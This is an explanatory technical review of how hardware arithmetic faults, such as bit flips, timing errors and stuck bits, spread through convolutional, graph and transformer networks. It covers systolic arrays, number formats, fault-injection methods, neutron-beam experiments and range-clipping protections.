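# How arithmetic faults change the outputs of convolutional networks, graph networks and transformers

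## Arithmetic faults, matrix products and the three model families

An arithmetic fault is a hardware error that makes a multiplication, an addition or a stored number wrong without stopping the program. It can happen when a signal reaches its register too late, a stray particle turns a 0 into a 1, or a manufacturing defect keeps a wire stuck at one value. Nearly all of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication on numbers that are already approximate, so many errors don't change its answer. Whether an error makes the answer badly wrong depends mostly on how large the error is and where it occurs.

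Lowering a chip's supply voltage saves energy but slows its circuits, and below some voltage they start to return wrong results. Faults also occur in ordinary data centres. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a paper on detecting incorrect matrix products, cites two reports from 2021, one in which Google traced silent errors to manufacturing defects in processor cores and one in which Meta described such errors across its fleet.

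Research on arithmetic faults covers three families of models. Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image to classify it or find objects in it. Graph networks process items joined by links, such as papers that cite each other. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, process a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image) and combine information from different tokens. Most of the experiments corrupt the arithmetic during inference, when a model whose weights were fixed by training is run on new inputs.

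### MAC units and systolic arrays

The basic circuit is the multiply-accumulate unit, or MAC unit. It multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, which sits in a register named the accumulator. One neuron's output takes one such sum:

y_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i

Here the a_j are activations (the values that the previous layer computed for this input), the w_ij are weights and b_i is a constant. The neuron then applies a simple non-linear function to y_i, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sums for every neuron in a layer and every input in a batch together make up a matrix product.

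A systolic array is a grid of MAC units that pass data to their neighbours every clock cycle. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes the one in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The chip first loads one weight into each unit, where it stays. Activations then enter from the left and move one unit to the right per cycle. In the first column, the top unit computes w_11 a_1 and passes the result down, the next unit adds w_12 a_2 and passes the sum down, and after N cycles the complete sum y_1 comes out at the bottom. The second column receives the same activations one cycle later and outputs y_2. An N × N array processes a batch of B inputs in 2N + B cycles.

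The first TPU had a grid of 256 × 256 units (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Each unit multiplied 8-bit integers, and 32-bit accumulators below the grid collected the 16-bit products. By Zhang's formula, a batch of 256 inputs takes 768 ticks, during which the grid does about 16.8 million multiply-adds.

Engineers call this layout weight-stationary. In an output-stationary array, the weights move as well, and each unit keeps the running sum for one output until that sum is complete. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (Maras, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) studies an output-stationary array with 32 × 32 units, 8-bit operands and 24-bit accumulators. Graphics processors (GPUs) instead run many parallel threads, and newer ones also have small circuits that multiply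 4 × 4 matrices in one step.

Accumulators are wider than their operands because they must hold the sum of many products. The largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers is 16,384, and a signed 24-bit register holds values up to 8,388,607, so it can add at least 511 products without overflowing. Real sums seldom come near that limit, so the top bits usually just repeat the sign, and an error in one of them produces a number far outside the layer's normal range.

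### How each family reduces to matrix products

A convolutional layer takes a weighted sum at each position of its sliding filter. If the filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and the input has 64 channels (64 numbers per pixel), each sum adds 576 products. The layer's output is then the product of two matrices. Each row of the first matrix holds the 576 numbers under the filter at one position, and each column of the second holds the 576 weights of one filter. The output has a row for each position and a column for each filter. The accelerator in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) computes convolutions this way, a method called convolution unrolling.

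A graph layer starts from a table H that has one row of numbers for each node. The version that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced is

H′ = σ(ÂHW)

where W holds the weights and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. Â comes from the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever a link joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling add a link from every node to itself and then divide each entry by √(d_i d_j), where d_i and d_j count the links of the two nodes. The product ÂH replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Multiplying by W then mixes the numbers within each row. The first product is sparse, meaning that most entries of Â are zero and the software skips them. In Cora, a standard test set of 2,708 documents and 5,429 citation links, Â has about 7.3 million entries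 and fewer than 14,000 of them differ from zero.

Transformers need more matrix products per layer. A transformer block takes a matrix X with one row per token and multiplies it by three weight matrices to produce queries Q, keys K and values V. The product QKᵀ scores every token against every other. Softmax converts each row of scores into positive fractions that sum to 1, and multiplying these fractions by V gives each token a weighted average of the tokens' values. Another product, usually labelled O, maps these averages back to the block's normal width. A small feed-forward network then widens each row with one product and narrows it with another. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the rows go from 3,072 numbers to 16,384 and back (Huang, Di and Li, 2026, *Not All Errors Are Equal*).

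In two of these products, QKᵀ and the multiplication by V, both operands are activations, whereas a convolutional or graph layer always has at least one operand that is fixed before the input arrives. The transformer block also contains steps that are not matrix products. Normalisation rescales each row by its own statistics, and residual connections add a stage's input to its output. Both involve little arithmetic, but they affect how far an error spreads and come up repeatedly in the experiments on language models.

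### Late signals, flipped bits and stuck bits

A timing error occurs when a circuit has not finished its sum by the clock tick and the register captures whatever values the wires carry at that instant. Low voltage, high clock frequency, ageing and small differences between transistors all make timing errors more likely. The top bits of a sum tend to fail first, because a carry has to pass through the lower bits to reach them. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models on low-voltage chips, treats timing errors as the main source of transient faults.

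Radiation also causes transient faults. A neutron that strikes a transistor can flip a bit in memory or send a spike of current through a logic circuit, though the spike causes an error only if a register captures it. Engineers call these soft errors because they usually don't damage the device. In software, both appear as a bit with the wrong value.

A stuck bit is a permanent fault, so it affects every run. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, 2020) models the effect of stuck bits in a TPU-like array. If bit p of a weight register always reads 1 and the loaded weight has a 0 there, the unit adds an extra 2^p times the activation to its column's sum. If the weight already has a 1 there, the fault has no effect. Zhang and colleagues simulated permanent faults at the level of logic gates and found that four faulty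 MAC units out of about 65,000 cut a speech-recognition network's accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%. The drop is this large partly because a weight matrix too big for the grid is processed in tiles, so each unit handles many weights. In a layer of 2,000 × 2,000 weights, one faulty unit on a 256 × 256 grid handles up to 64 of them.

The distinction between transient and permanent faults is less clear than described above. Maras and colleagues point out that a systolic array routinely uses its slowest path, whereas a general-purpose processor may do so only on rare instruction sequences. A slightly too slow MAC unit in a systolic array therefore keeps making timing errors, and in practice it behaves much like a defective one.

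The effect of a fault depends as much on where it occurs as on its cause. A computation fault corrupts a result as the processor produces it, while a memory fault corrupts a stored number. Huang and colleagues imitate computation faults by flipping a bit in an activation just after a layer computes it, and memory faults by flipping a bit in a weight before the layer uses it. A wrong activation affects only one input, or one step in generating an answer, whereas a wrong weight stays wrong until it is reloaded. Language models add an intermediate case because they generate one token at a time and store the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. An activation error that gets into this cache affects every later token.

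Many studies leave out memory faults on the assumption that error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits stored alongside the data, already repair them. Xie and colleagues do so explicitly. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *RangeGuard* that this is too optimistic for the stacked memory on modern GPUs, where 2 bytes of redundancy guard each 32-byte block but some common defects can corrupt 4 bytes at once. ECC on memory also does not protect against a wrong sum inside a MAC unit, because the result is already wrong when it reaches memory.

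### How one wrong number spreads through C = AB

Each element of a matrix product C = AB is a sum of products:

c_ij = Σ_ℓ a_iℓ b_ℓj

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability*, distinguish errors by where they enter this formula.

- If one entry a_iℓ of A is off by δ, every c_ij in row i moves by δ·b_ℓj. The other rows do not contain a_iℓ and stay correct.
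- If one entry b_ℓj of B is off by δ, every c_ij in column j moves by a_iℓ·δ, and the other columns stay correct.
- If the operands are right and the accumulator slips by ε while computing c_ij, that one element moves by ε.

For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Flipping bit 6 of the 1 in A makes it 65 and changes the first row of C to (339, 406). Flipping bit 6 of the 5 in B makes it 69 and changes the first column of C to (83, 235). Flipping bit 10 of the first accumulated sum changes 19 to 1,043 and leaves the other entries of C unchanged. An operand error has no effect where the faulty value is multiplied by zero, and ReLU produces many zeros.

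When a layer multiplies activations by weights, with one row per token, a wrong activation corrupts all the features of one token, while a wrong weight corrupts one feature of every token. In a convolution, a 3 × 3 filter covers each stored activation at up to nine positions, so a wrong one corrupts up to nine rows, which form a small patch of the image in every output channel. A wrong weight still corrupts one whole channel.

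In a graph layer, errors spread along the links between nodes. If feature ℓ of node i is off by δ, feature j of node v changes by Â_vi·δ·w_ℓj before the non-linear function. All features of node i and its neighbours can therefore change, and after a second layer the neighbours' neighbours can too. The entries of Â reduce the error that is passed on. If node i and a neighbour each have 100 links, the neighbour receives only a hundredth of the error.

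Attention can spread an error from one token to all the others. A wrong entry in one token's key changes a column of the scores QKᵀ, and so changes how strongly every token attends to that one. Softmax limits the damage because its outputs lie between 0 and 1, however large the score. It does not bound an error in a token's value vector, which enters the weighted sum for every token that attends to it.

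Faults in real hardware do not always produce these shapes. If a bit flips in an activation register halfway along a row of a weight-stationary array, the units to the left have already used the right value and only those to the right receive the wrong one, so part of a row of C is corrupt. A central criticism in *ENFOR-SA* (2026), a paper on simulating faults in systolic arrays, is that studies that flip one bit in one output miss this. A permanent fault in a weight register corrupts a column, and *FLARE* (2026) uses that pattern to work out which unit is broken. For GPUs, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) describes errors that affect a single element, a line or a block of the output. One reason an error can spread beyond one element is that GPU threads run in groups of 32, and a fault in the logic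 that manages a group can corrupt the work of all 32.

The same algebra can be used to detect errors, a method called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT). Multiplying the column sums of A by B must give the column sums of C. In the example, the column sums of A are (4, 6), so those of C should be (62, 72), which matches 19 + 43 and 22 + 50. With the faulty accumulator, the first column adds up to 1,086, and the mismatch of 1,024 reveals the error. The check misses errors already present in A when the sums are taken. If the 1 in A had turned into 65 by then, the predicted and actual sums of the first column would both be 382. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance for small mismatches.

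### What a single bit is worth

How large δ is depends on the number format and on which bit flips. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction known as the mantissa, and its value is

x = ± 2^(e − bias) × 1.m

where e is the stored exponent and m the mantissa bits. The 16-bit format float16 has five exponent bits and a bias of 15. The 32-bit format float32 has eight exponent bits and a bias of 127, and bfloat16 keeps the same exponent but cuts the mantissa down so that the number fits into 16 bits.

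Ko and colleagues analyze the bits one by one. Flipping the sign gives an error of exactly 2|x|, and flipping a mantissa bit changes x by at most half its size. The damage comes from flipping exponent bit p, which multiplies or divides x by 2^(2^p). In float16, the number 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes the exponent to 11110, or 30, and the value to 2^15 = 32,768. The same flip in 1.0 changes the exponent from 01111 to 11111, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number".

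In the int8 format, by contrast, a stored whole number between −128 and 127 represents that many steps of a fixed size, so flipping the top bit always changes the value by 128 steps. The table shows the effect of flipping the top exponent bit, or the top bit in int8, with an example step of 1/16.

| Format | 0.5 becomes | 1.0 becomes | 4.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 32,768 | infinity | 0.00006 |
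| bfloat16 and float32 | 1.7 × 10^38 | infinity | 1.2 × 10^−38 |
| int8, step 1/16 | −7.5 | −7.0 | −4.0 |

In bfloat16 and float32 the flip multiplies a value below 1 by 2^128. The last column shows that the size of the error depends on the direction of the flip. Numbers of 2 or more already have a 1 in the top exponent bit, so the flip shrinks them almost to nothing, and the error is no bigger than the number itself. Most weights are well below 1 in size, so the flip makes them much larger. It also turns zero into 2.0 in all three floating-point formats. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) reports that the worst error grows like 2^B for an integer of B bits and like 2^(2^E) for a floating-point number with E exponent bits.

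Errors in an integer accumulator follow a simpler rule, because flipping bit k changes the sum by 2^k. In a 24-bit accumulator, that is a change of 1 at the lowest bit and about 4.2 million at bit 22. The change that reaches the next layer may be much smaller, because a chip that works in int8 has to convert the sum back to 8 bits. If it divides by 256, rounds, and clips to the int8 range, a sum of 3,000 becomes 12. Flipping bit 3 changes the sum to 2,992, which still gives 12. Flipping bit 20 raises the sum to over a million, but clipping caps the result at 127. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* counts both rounding and clipping as ways an accelerator masks its own faults. A layer whose output stays in floating point has no such cap.

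### Outcomes and error rates

Reliability engineers classify faulty runs by their outcome, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues give the usual definitions. A masked fault has no effect on the program's output. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) stops the program or crashes the system. Silent data corruption (SDC) means the program finishes with a wrong output and no warning. DUEs are disruptive but noticeable. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 GPUs, in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times.

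SDC is the least consistently defined of these terms. For image models, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues distinguish tolerable SDCs, which change the numbers in the last layer but not the classification or the detected objects, from critical SDCs, which change those as well. For language models, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any token that differs from the fault-free output as an SDC, even a harmless synonym, so its SDC rates are not directly comparable with a rate of wrong answers.

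Most injection studies set the severity of faults through the bit error rate (BER), the probability that any given bit flips. The expected number of flips is then

values exposed × bits per value × bit error rate

Ko and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, by flipping only the top exponent bit of its bfloat16 numbers. Each trial involves about 1 billion weights and 156 billion activations, with one bit exposed in each value. At a flip rate of 10^−11, a trial averages roughly 1.5 flips, and accuracy fell nearly to that of random guessing in 10 of 100 trials. At 10^−12, the average is 0.15 flips, so about one trial in seven contains a flip if the flips are independent. Accuracy still collapsed in one of 100 trials. A single flip can evidently break the model, though most did not.

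The formula also shows that a BER means little on its own. In a layer with a million 32-bit results and a BER of 10^−6, the expected number of flips is 32 if every bit can flip. If the experimenter confines flips to one high bit, as Xie and colleagues do in several of their tests, the expected number is 1, though that flip will cause a large error. A model that computes more values also takes more flips at the same rate, which is one of several reasons to be careful when comparing error rates and accuracy figures across model families.

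### Levels of fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting values during a run and recording what changes. Experimenters can inject faults at the level of the circuit, the processor's instructions or the network's layers, with a tradeoff between realism and speed.

Circuit-level work simulates the hardware itself. Zhang and colleagues fixed individual nodes in a gate-level description of their array at 0 or 1. Others simulate a design's registers or model a GPU's internal structure. These methods capture the partial rows and lost thread groups that simpler ones miss. However, Chai and colleagues note that GPU simulators of this type can run orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU. The methods also need a description of the chip, which manufacturers of current GPUs do not publish.

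Instruction-level tools run the real program on a real GPU and flip bits in the registers its instructions use. Chai and colleagues used one of these tools, NVIDIA's NVBitFI. Because it can corrupt any register, including those that hold memory addresses, it can cause crashes as well as wrong numbers.

Layer-level injection is the simplest method. The program pauses before or after a layer, flips a bit in an activation or a weight, and continues. LLMFI, which Huang and colleagues wrote for language models, works this way and slows a run by only 10 to 15%, which made it practical to test 13 tasks on three models. It does not measure how often real hardware would produce such a flip.

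Studies of timing errors often combine analysis of the hardware with error injection in the model. *CREATE* (2026), on AI systems for robots, runs a detailed timing analysis of an array with 8-bit multipliers and 24-bit accumulators, then represents the errors in the model as random bit flips at a given BER. Maras and colleagues instead draw their errors from the distribution over bit positions that their gate-level simulation produced. Both rely on simulation to determine which errors occur.

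Physical experiments avoid that reliance. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues placed GPUs in a neutron beam, which exposes the whole chip instead of only the registers a tool can reach. They saw only the final output, however, so they could not tell where a fault began. When they compared the beam with software injection on an object-detection network, injecting single bit flips gave a misdetection rate several times lower than the beam did. Injecting more complex patterns, such as a random value in every thread of a group, gave a rate close to the beam's.

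## Bit flips and radiation faults in convolutional networks

Engineers studying hardware faults in modern neural networks started with image classifiers, partly because self-driving cars were beginning to use them. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, limits the chip that runs a car's network to fewer than 10 silent corruptions per billion hours. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, tested whether an accelerator could meet that limit when particles flip its bits.

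They simulated four networks. ConvNet, the smallest, has three convolutional and two fully connected layers (matrix layers in which every output depends on every input) and sorts small CIFAR-10 pictures into 10 classes. AlexNet and CaffeNet have five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and NiN has 12 convolutional layers and no fully connected ones. These three sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Each run flipped one bit in one latch, a small storage element between a MAC unit's circuits. They did 3,000 runs per latch and counted a run as SDC if its top-ranked class differed from the fault-free one.

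### Number formats and bit positions

Li and colleagues ran the networks in six number formats, and the choice of format mattered more than the choice among the three larger networks. In AlexNet, a flipped bit changed the answer in 0.38% of runs with float32 and in 7.19% with a 32-bit fixed-point format that has 21 integer bits. Another 32-bit fixed-point format, with 5 integer bits and a longer fraction, cut the rate by a factor of about 240. In CaffeNet, flipping bit 30 changed the answer in 26.65% of runs with the 21-integer-bit format, where that bit is worth about a million, and in 0.22% with the 5-integer-bit format, where it is worth 16.

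The wide format has far more range than the network needs. AlexNet's correct activations run from about −692 to 663 in the first layer and from −5.5 to 15.8 in the last, so a value of a million can only be an error. The narrow format cannot hold anything above 32 and therefore clips many of AlexNet's correct values. An SDC rate compares faulty runs with fault-free ones, so it does not count any accuracy lost to clipping.

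In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits caused silent data corruption (SDC), and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. Float16 was safer than float32 because its exponent cannot produce such large numbers. In NiN, the SDC rate was 0.28% with float16 and 1.62% with float32.

The effect of permanent faults also depends on bit position. Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, found that AlexNet, ResNet-50, VGG16 and LeNet5 lost under 1% of their accuracy with 5% of an array's units faulty. They sort faults by the output bits they can reach, and propose switching off units when the errors are too large. Zhang and colleagues' speech network lost almost half its accuracy to four faulty units, but those faults were at random places in the circuit and were not mitigated.

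A fault's position in the MAC pipeline has a similar effect. In *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network* (2024), faults in the 32-bit accumulator registers caused the largest errors, but these seldom propagated because of the rounding step that follows. Faults in the 8-bit registers after that step propagated much more often but caused smaller errors.

### From one wrong activation to the answer

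A bit flip in one activation in an early layer spreads to a 3 × 3 patch in every channel after one layer of 3 × 3 filters, and to a 5 × 5 patch after another. In VGG16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, a wrong value in the first layer's output can reach 12 or 13 of the 14 positions in each direction by the last convolutional layer. Pooling layers speed up this spread because they shrink the image while the patch keeps growing.

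A large error noticeably changes more of the region it can reach than a small one does, because each layer multiplies the error by a weight. If the weight is 0.05, an error of 0.5 becomes 0.025 in the next layer and will probably be negligible beside the other 575 products in the sum for a 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels. An error of 30,000 becomes 1,500 and dominates the sum.

When the wrong activation is huge and positive, every filter with a positive weight at that point outputs a huge positive number over the patch. Every filter with a negative weight there outputs a huge negative number, which ReLU turns into zero. The error in a zeroed channel is no more than its correct value, which is usually small.

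Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, commonly 2 × 2. For example, a window with the values 1.2, 0.4, 2.0 and 0.7 outputs 2.0.

- If an error raises 0.4 to 1.9, the output stays 2.0 and the error is gone.
- If an error lowers 2.0 to 0, the output becomes 1.2.
- If an error raises 0.4 to 500, the output is 500.

Pooling removes many small errors but always passes on a large positive one. Li and colleagues found that ReLU and pooling together masked 84.36% of faults before they reached AlexNet's last layer. Only about one in 18 of the errors that reached it changed the ranking of the classes. They concluded that the size of the wrong values mattered more than their number. In AlexNet, 80% of the wrong values lay outside the layer's normal range when an error changed the answer, compared with 9.67% when it did not.

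A wrong weight initially corrupts a much larger area, a whole output channel. Li and colleagues studied the Eyeriss accelerator, which keeps filter weights in a small memory beside each MAC unit. A flip in that memory changed AlexNet's answer in 3.17% of runs, compared with 0.16% for the large buffer that holds activations. None of the 3,000 flips in the registers for image data changed the answer, since each of those values affects only one row. The filter memories also hold many more bits than the latches. For NiN, Li and colleagues estimated 3.9 failures per billion hours from the filter memories and 0.004 from the arithmetic path. ConvNet was far more vulnerable. About 70% of flips in the large buffer changed its answer, and the estimate for that buffer alone was 87 failures per billion hours. These estimates assume a version of Eyeriss scaled up to newer chip technology, so they're better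 for comparing components than for predicting failure rates.

Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) measured in *FAT* how a faulty channel affects accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network has one-bit weights and activations, each either −1 or 1, and classifies 84.57% of images correctly. They forced one channel at a time to a constant value. Fixing the worst of the 64 channels in the second layer at 1 cut accuracy to 50.83%, while fixing the least important one hardly changed it. In the later convolutional layers, which have 256 channels, accuracy stayed at or above 82% even in the worst case. Because a fault cannot make a weight or activation too large in this network, the loss comes entirely from missing information.

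### Why batch normalisation does not help

In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in the first two layers rarely changed the answer. Li and colleagues traced this to the local response normalisation that follows those layers, which divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the squares of the activations at the same position in neighbouring channels, including its own. With AlexNet's original constants, an isolated large activation *a* becomes roughly 1,000/√*a*, so a value that a bit flip has raised to 10,000 becomes 10, and one raised to a million becomes 1. The normalisation also shrinks the neighbouring channels almost to zero at that position, but this does much less harm than the large value would have done. When Li and colleagues injected faults into the first layer, the distance between faulty and correct activations dropped sharply after the normalisation. In NiN and ConvNet,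 which have no such step, the distance stayed roughly level.

They recommended using such layers where possible. Later networks such as ResNet mostly use batch normalisation instead, and the protection doesn't carry over. Batch normalisation computes

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

for each value x in a channel. During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the current batch of images. At inference they are constants saved from training, as are γ and β, so the layer just multiplies each number by a constant and adds another. With μ = 0.2, σ = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, a correct value of 0.7 becomes 1, and a corrupted value of 500.2 becomes 1,000. The layer has doubled the error. Nothing in the formula reacts to the fact that one input is absurd.

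If the layer did recompute its statistics, one enormous value among N would inflate σ so much that it could come out at no more than about √N standard deviations from the mean. It would also squeeze all the other values in the channel together. This is worth spelling out because Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, describe batch normalisation as spreading a corrupted value across its whole output, which they give as the reason to clip activations before it. That happens with batch statistics. With the fixed statistics of ordinary inference, an error stays where it was until the next convolution. Clipping first may still be useful, since a bound on the convolution's output is also a bound on everything after it. (Layer normalisation, the transformers' version, does recompute its statistics for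 every input.)

### Which layers are most sensitive

*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) related the fault rate to the network's accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues had followed single faults. Its injection tool, also called Ares, matched real hardware to within 12%. The study found that fault tolerance varied by orders of magnitude with the model, the type of layer and its structure. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) found different cutoff rates for different layers of one AlexNet when random flips hit the stored weights. The damage came mainly from 0-to-1 flips in the weights' top bits, which pushed the layer's activations well outside their usual range.

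Li and colleagues found that the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet were more sensitive to faults than the convolutional layers. An error in a fully connected layer spreads to every output and passes through few later layers before the network ranks the classes. In Zahid and colleagues' one-bit network, by contrast, the last two layers were the least sensitive. Each has 512 outputs, none of which can be larger than 1.

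Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, flipped one random bit in one random output of a chosen layer, 100 times per layer. The most critical layer was the last one in a simple 12-layer network for traffic signs, but the first max-pooling layer in VGG16 and VGG19, which were tested on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. In the VGG networks, the convolutional layers also became less critical with depth. Beyer and colleagues suggest that this is because early layers extract the essential features. Another possible factor is that a flip in a pooling layer's output comes too late for that layer to filter it out.

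They also corrupted one type of operation at a time in another traffic-sign classifier, modelled on VGG. Errors in additions did more damage than errors in multiplications, although the network has fewer additions of the kind they tested. This is because its activation function, a variant of ReLU, treats positive and negative inputs in separate branches and adds the results. A fault in the addition affects the layer's final output, whereas one in a multiplication affects only the negative branch. Beyer and colleagues report that accuracy falls linearly as the probability of injection rises. In the tests that inject at most one fault per run, this follows from the design, because the average combines runs with a fault and runs without.

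These rankings give the damage per fault, but real faults are not spread evenly across layers. VGG16 has about 124 million of its 138 million weights in its fully connected layers, which do under 1% of its multiplications. Memory faults would therefore mostly hit the fully connected layers, and computation faults would mostly hit the convolutional ones. The rankings may also be unstable. Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, found that fault tolerance differed substantially between networks trained with identical settings, and by up to tenfold between ways of encoding the same weights.

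### Neutron beams and the shape of errors

In the studies so far, researchers chose which faults to inject, mostly single bit flips. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues instead exposed two NVIDIA GPUs, a K40 and a newer V100, to neutron beams, so they did not control which faults occurred. The beams delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level. The GPUs ran ResNet, which classifies images, and three object detectors: YOLOv1, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The experiment covered the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of normal operation. Errors stayed below one per 1,000 runs, so two particles seldom struck the same run.

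They also irradiated the GPUs while running GEMM, the standard routine for multiplying matrices, which accounts for 70% to 86% of these networks' operations. They compared GEMM's output with the correct product and sorted the errors into four shapes.

- A single error corrupts one element, which in a convolutional layer is one channel at one position.
- A line error corrupts several elements in one row or column. In the layout where rows are positions and columns are filters, that means many channels at one position, or many positions in one channel.
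- A square error corrupts four or more elements that form a rectangle, so several channels go wrong over several positions.
- A random error corrupts scattered elements.

Most of the errors affected more than one element, although a single particle caused each one. Square errors, potentially the worst for a network, occur when a fault disrupts thread scheduling and corrupts a whole tile of the product.

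This explains why error-correcting codes (ECC) reduced the networks' rate of silent errors by only 14% to 22%, although they cut GEMM's rate by roughly a factor of ten. ECC repairs flips in registers and caches, which mostly cause single and line errors that a network would often have masked anyway. It does not correct the scheduler faults that cause the square errors. With ECC on, the share of silent errors that changed the detected objects rose from 8% to 61% in YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% in Faster R-CNN. ECC also increased crashes by up to 30%, because it stops the program when it finds a double flip that it cannot repair.

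Those shares are hard to accept as reported. If ECC reduced total errors by 21% and 61% of the remaining errors were critical, critical errors became about six times as frequent with ECC on, and there is no obvious way for ECC to cause them. Small counts could explain the apparent increase. The safer conclusion is that ECC removed mainly harmless errors.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected different kinds of faults into YOLOv3 on the V100. With float32, a single bit flip changed the output in 2.9% of cases. Writing zeros into one register of all 32 threads in a group changed it in 4.0%, while writing random values changed the detected objects in 50.1%. Both register faults have the same shape in the matrix, so the size of the wrong numbers explains most of the difference, in line with what Li and colleagues had found for single flips. The mixture of fault types that came close to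 the beam's rate gave 8.66 times as many critical errors as single flips in float32, and 3.53 times as many in float16.

The match is less independent than it looks because, to save time, the injection runs used only video frames in which the beam had already caused critical errors, and those frames may be unusually fragile. The main point still holds, since single flips gave much lower rates on the same frames. Fault-injection studies still commonly use single flips. *RAPID-DNN* (October 2026), which is about dividing networks among parts of edge hardware, picks weights or activations at random and flips exactly one bit in each. This is a sensible way to model a memory fault but a poor way to model a scheduler fault on a GPU.

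### Newer networks and range limits

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) compares existing results for a dozen or so networks. When a fault hits the output of one neuron in an int8 network, the chance that it changes the classification is 0.15% for VGG19, 0.25% for ResNet-50, 0.7% for ShuffleNet and 0.8% for AlexNet. All four figures come from one follow-up study, and they suggest that the larger networks are not more fragile than AlexNet.

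Most networks mask most single faults, and the few that matter produce values outside the normal range. Li and colleagues had already built a detector on this idea in 2017. It recorded each layer's range of activations in fault-free runs, added a margin of 10%, and raised an alarm when a value fell outside. It caught 92.5% of the faults that caused SDC. Their later method, Ranger, clips such values to the limit instead, so the program doesn't have to repeat any work. It made the eight networks tested 3 to 50 times more resilient.

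Esposito and colleagues ran a harder test, applying five protection methods to five small networks for edge devices under two fault models. The first model flips a single bit in a float32 weight. The second flips the same bit in a cluster of activations, to imitate a faulty arithmetic core that handles several tiles of a matrix product. At its highest setting, the second model corrupts 4% of the values in 4% of the tiles, or 0.16% of all values (the article labels this rate 16%). The table shows what share of its fault-free accuracy each network lost, first when the top exponent bit of one weight flipped and then under the highest rate of activation errors. Adaptive Clipper, a variant of range limiting, retrains the network with the limits in place.

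| Network | Weight flip: unprotected | Ranger | Adaptive Clipper | Activation errors: unprotected | Ranger | Adaptive Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 39.1% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 28.5% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| MnasNet | 47.9% | 38.9% | 41.6% | 51.8% | 52.9% | 53.9% |
| MobileNet V2 | 16.7% | 16.6% | 7.4% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 16.7% |
| ResNet18 | 39.5% | 24.8% | 24.2% | 18.9% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 42.1% | 24.7% | 20.6% | 37.9% | 13.1% | 8.5% |

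A single flipped bit in one weight reduces the unprotected networks' accuracy by between a sixth and almost half on average. MobileNet V2 does best, and its activation function, ReLU6, already caps every activation at 6, which also explains why Ranger adds almost nothing to it. On MnasNet, range limits help little against weight flips and make results slightly worse under activation errors. Running every computation three times and taking a majority vote did better under activation errors, with a loss of 40.1%, but it triples the work. Esposito and colleagues estimate that range limits add between 0.3% and 7.5% more work.

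In ResNet18, moving the clipping step before batch normalisation and capping it at 6 reduced how often a weight flip in the top 13 bits changed a prediction, from 9.87% of flips to 3.52%. But when only the top exponent bit flipped, the share of accuracy lost rose from 39.5% to 50.0%. The change probably removed many moderate errors and left the worst ones, or made them worse. It also lowered fault-free accuracy from 85.7% to 77.0%.

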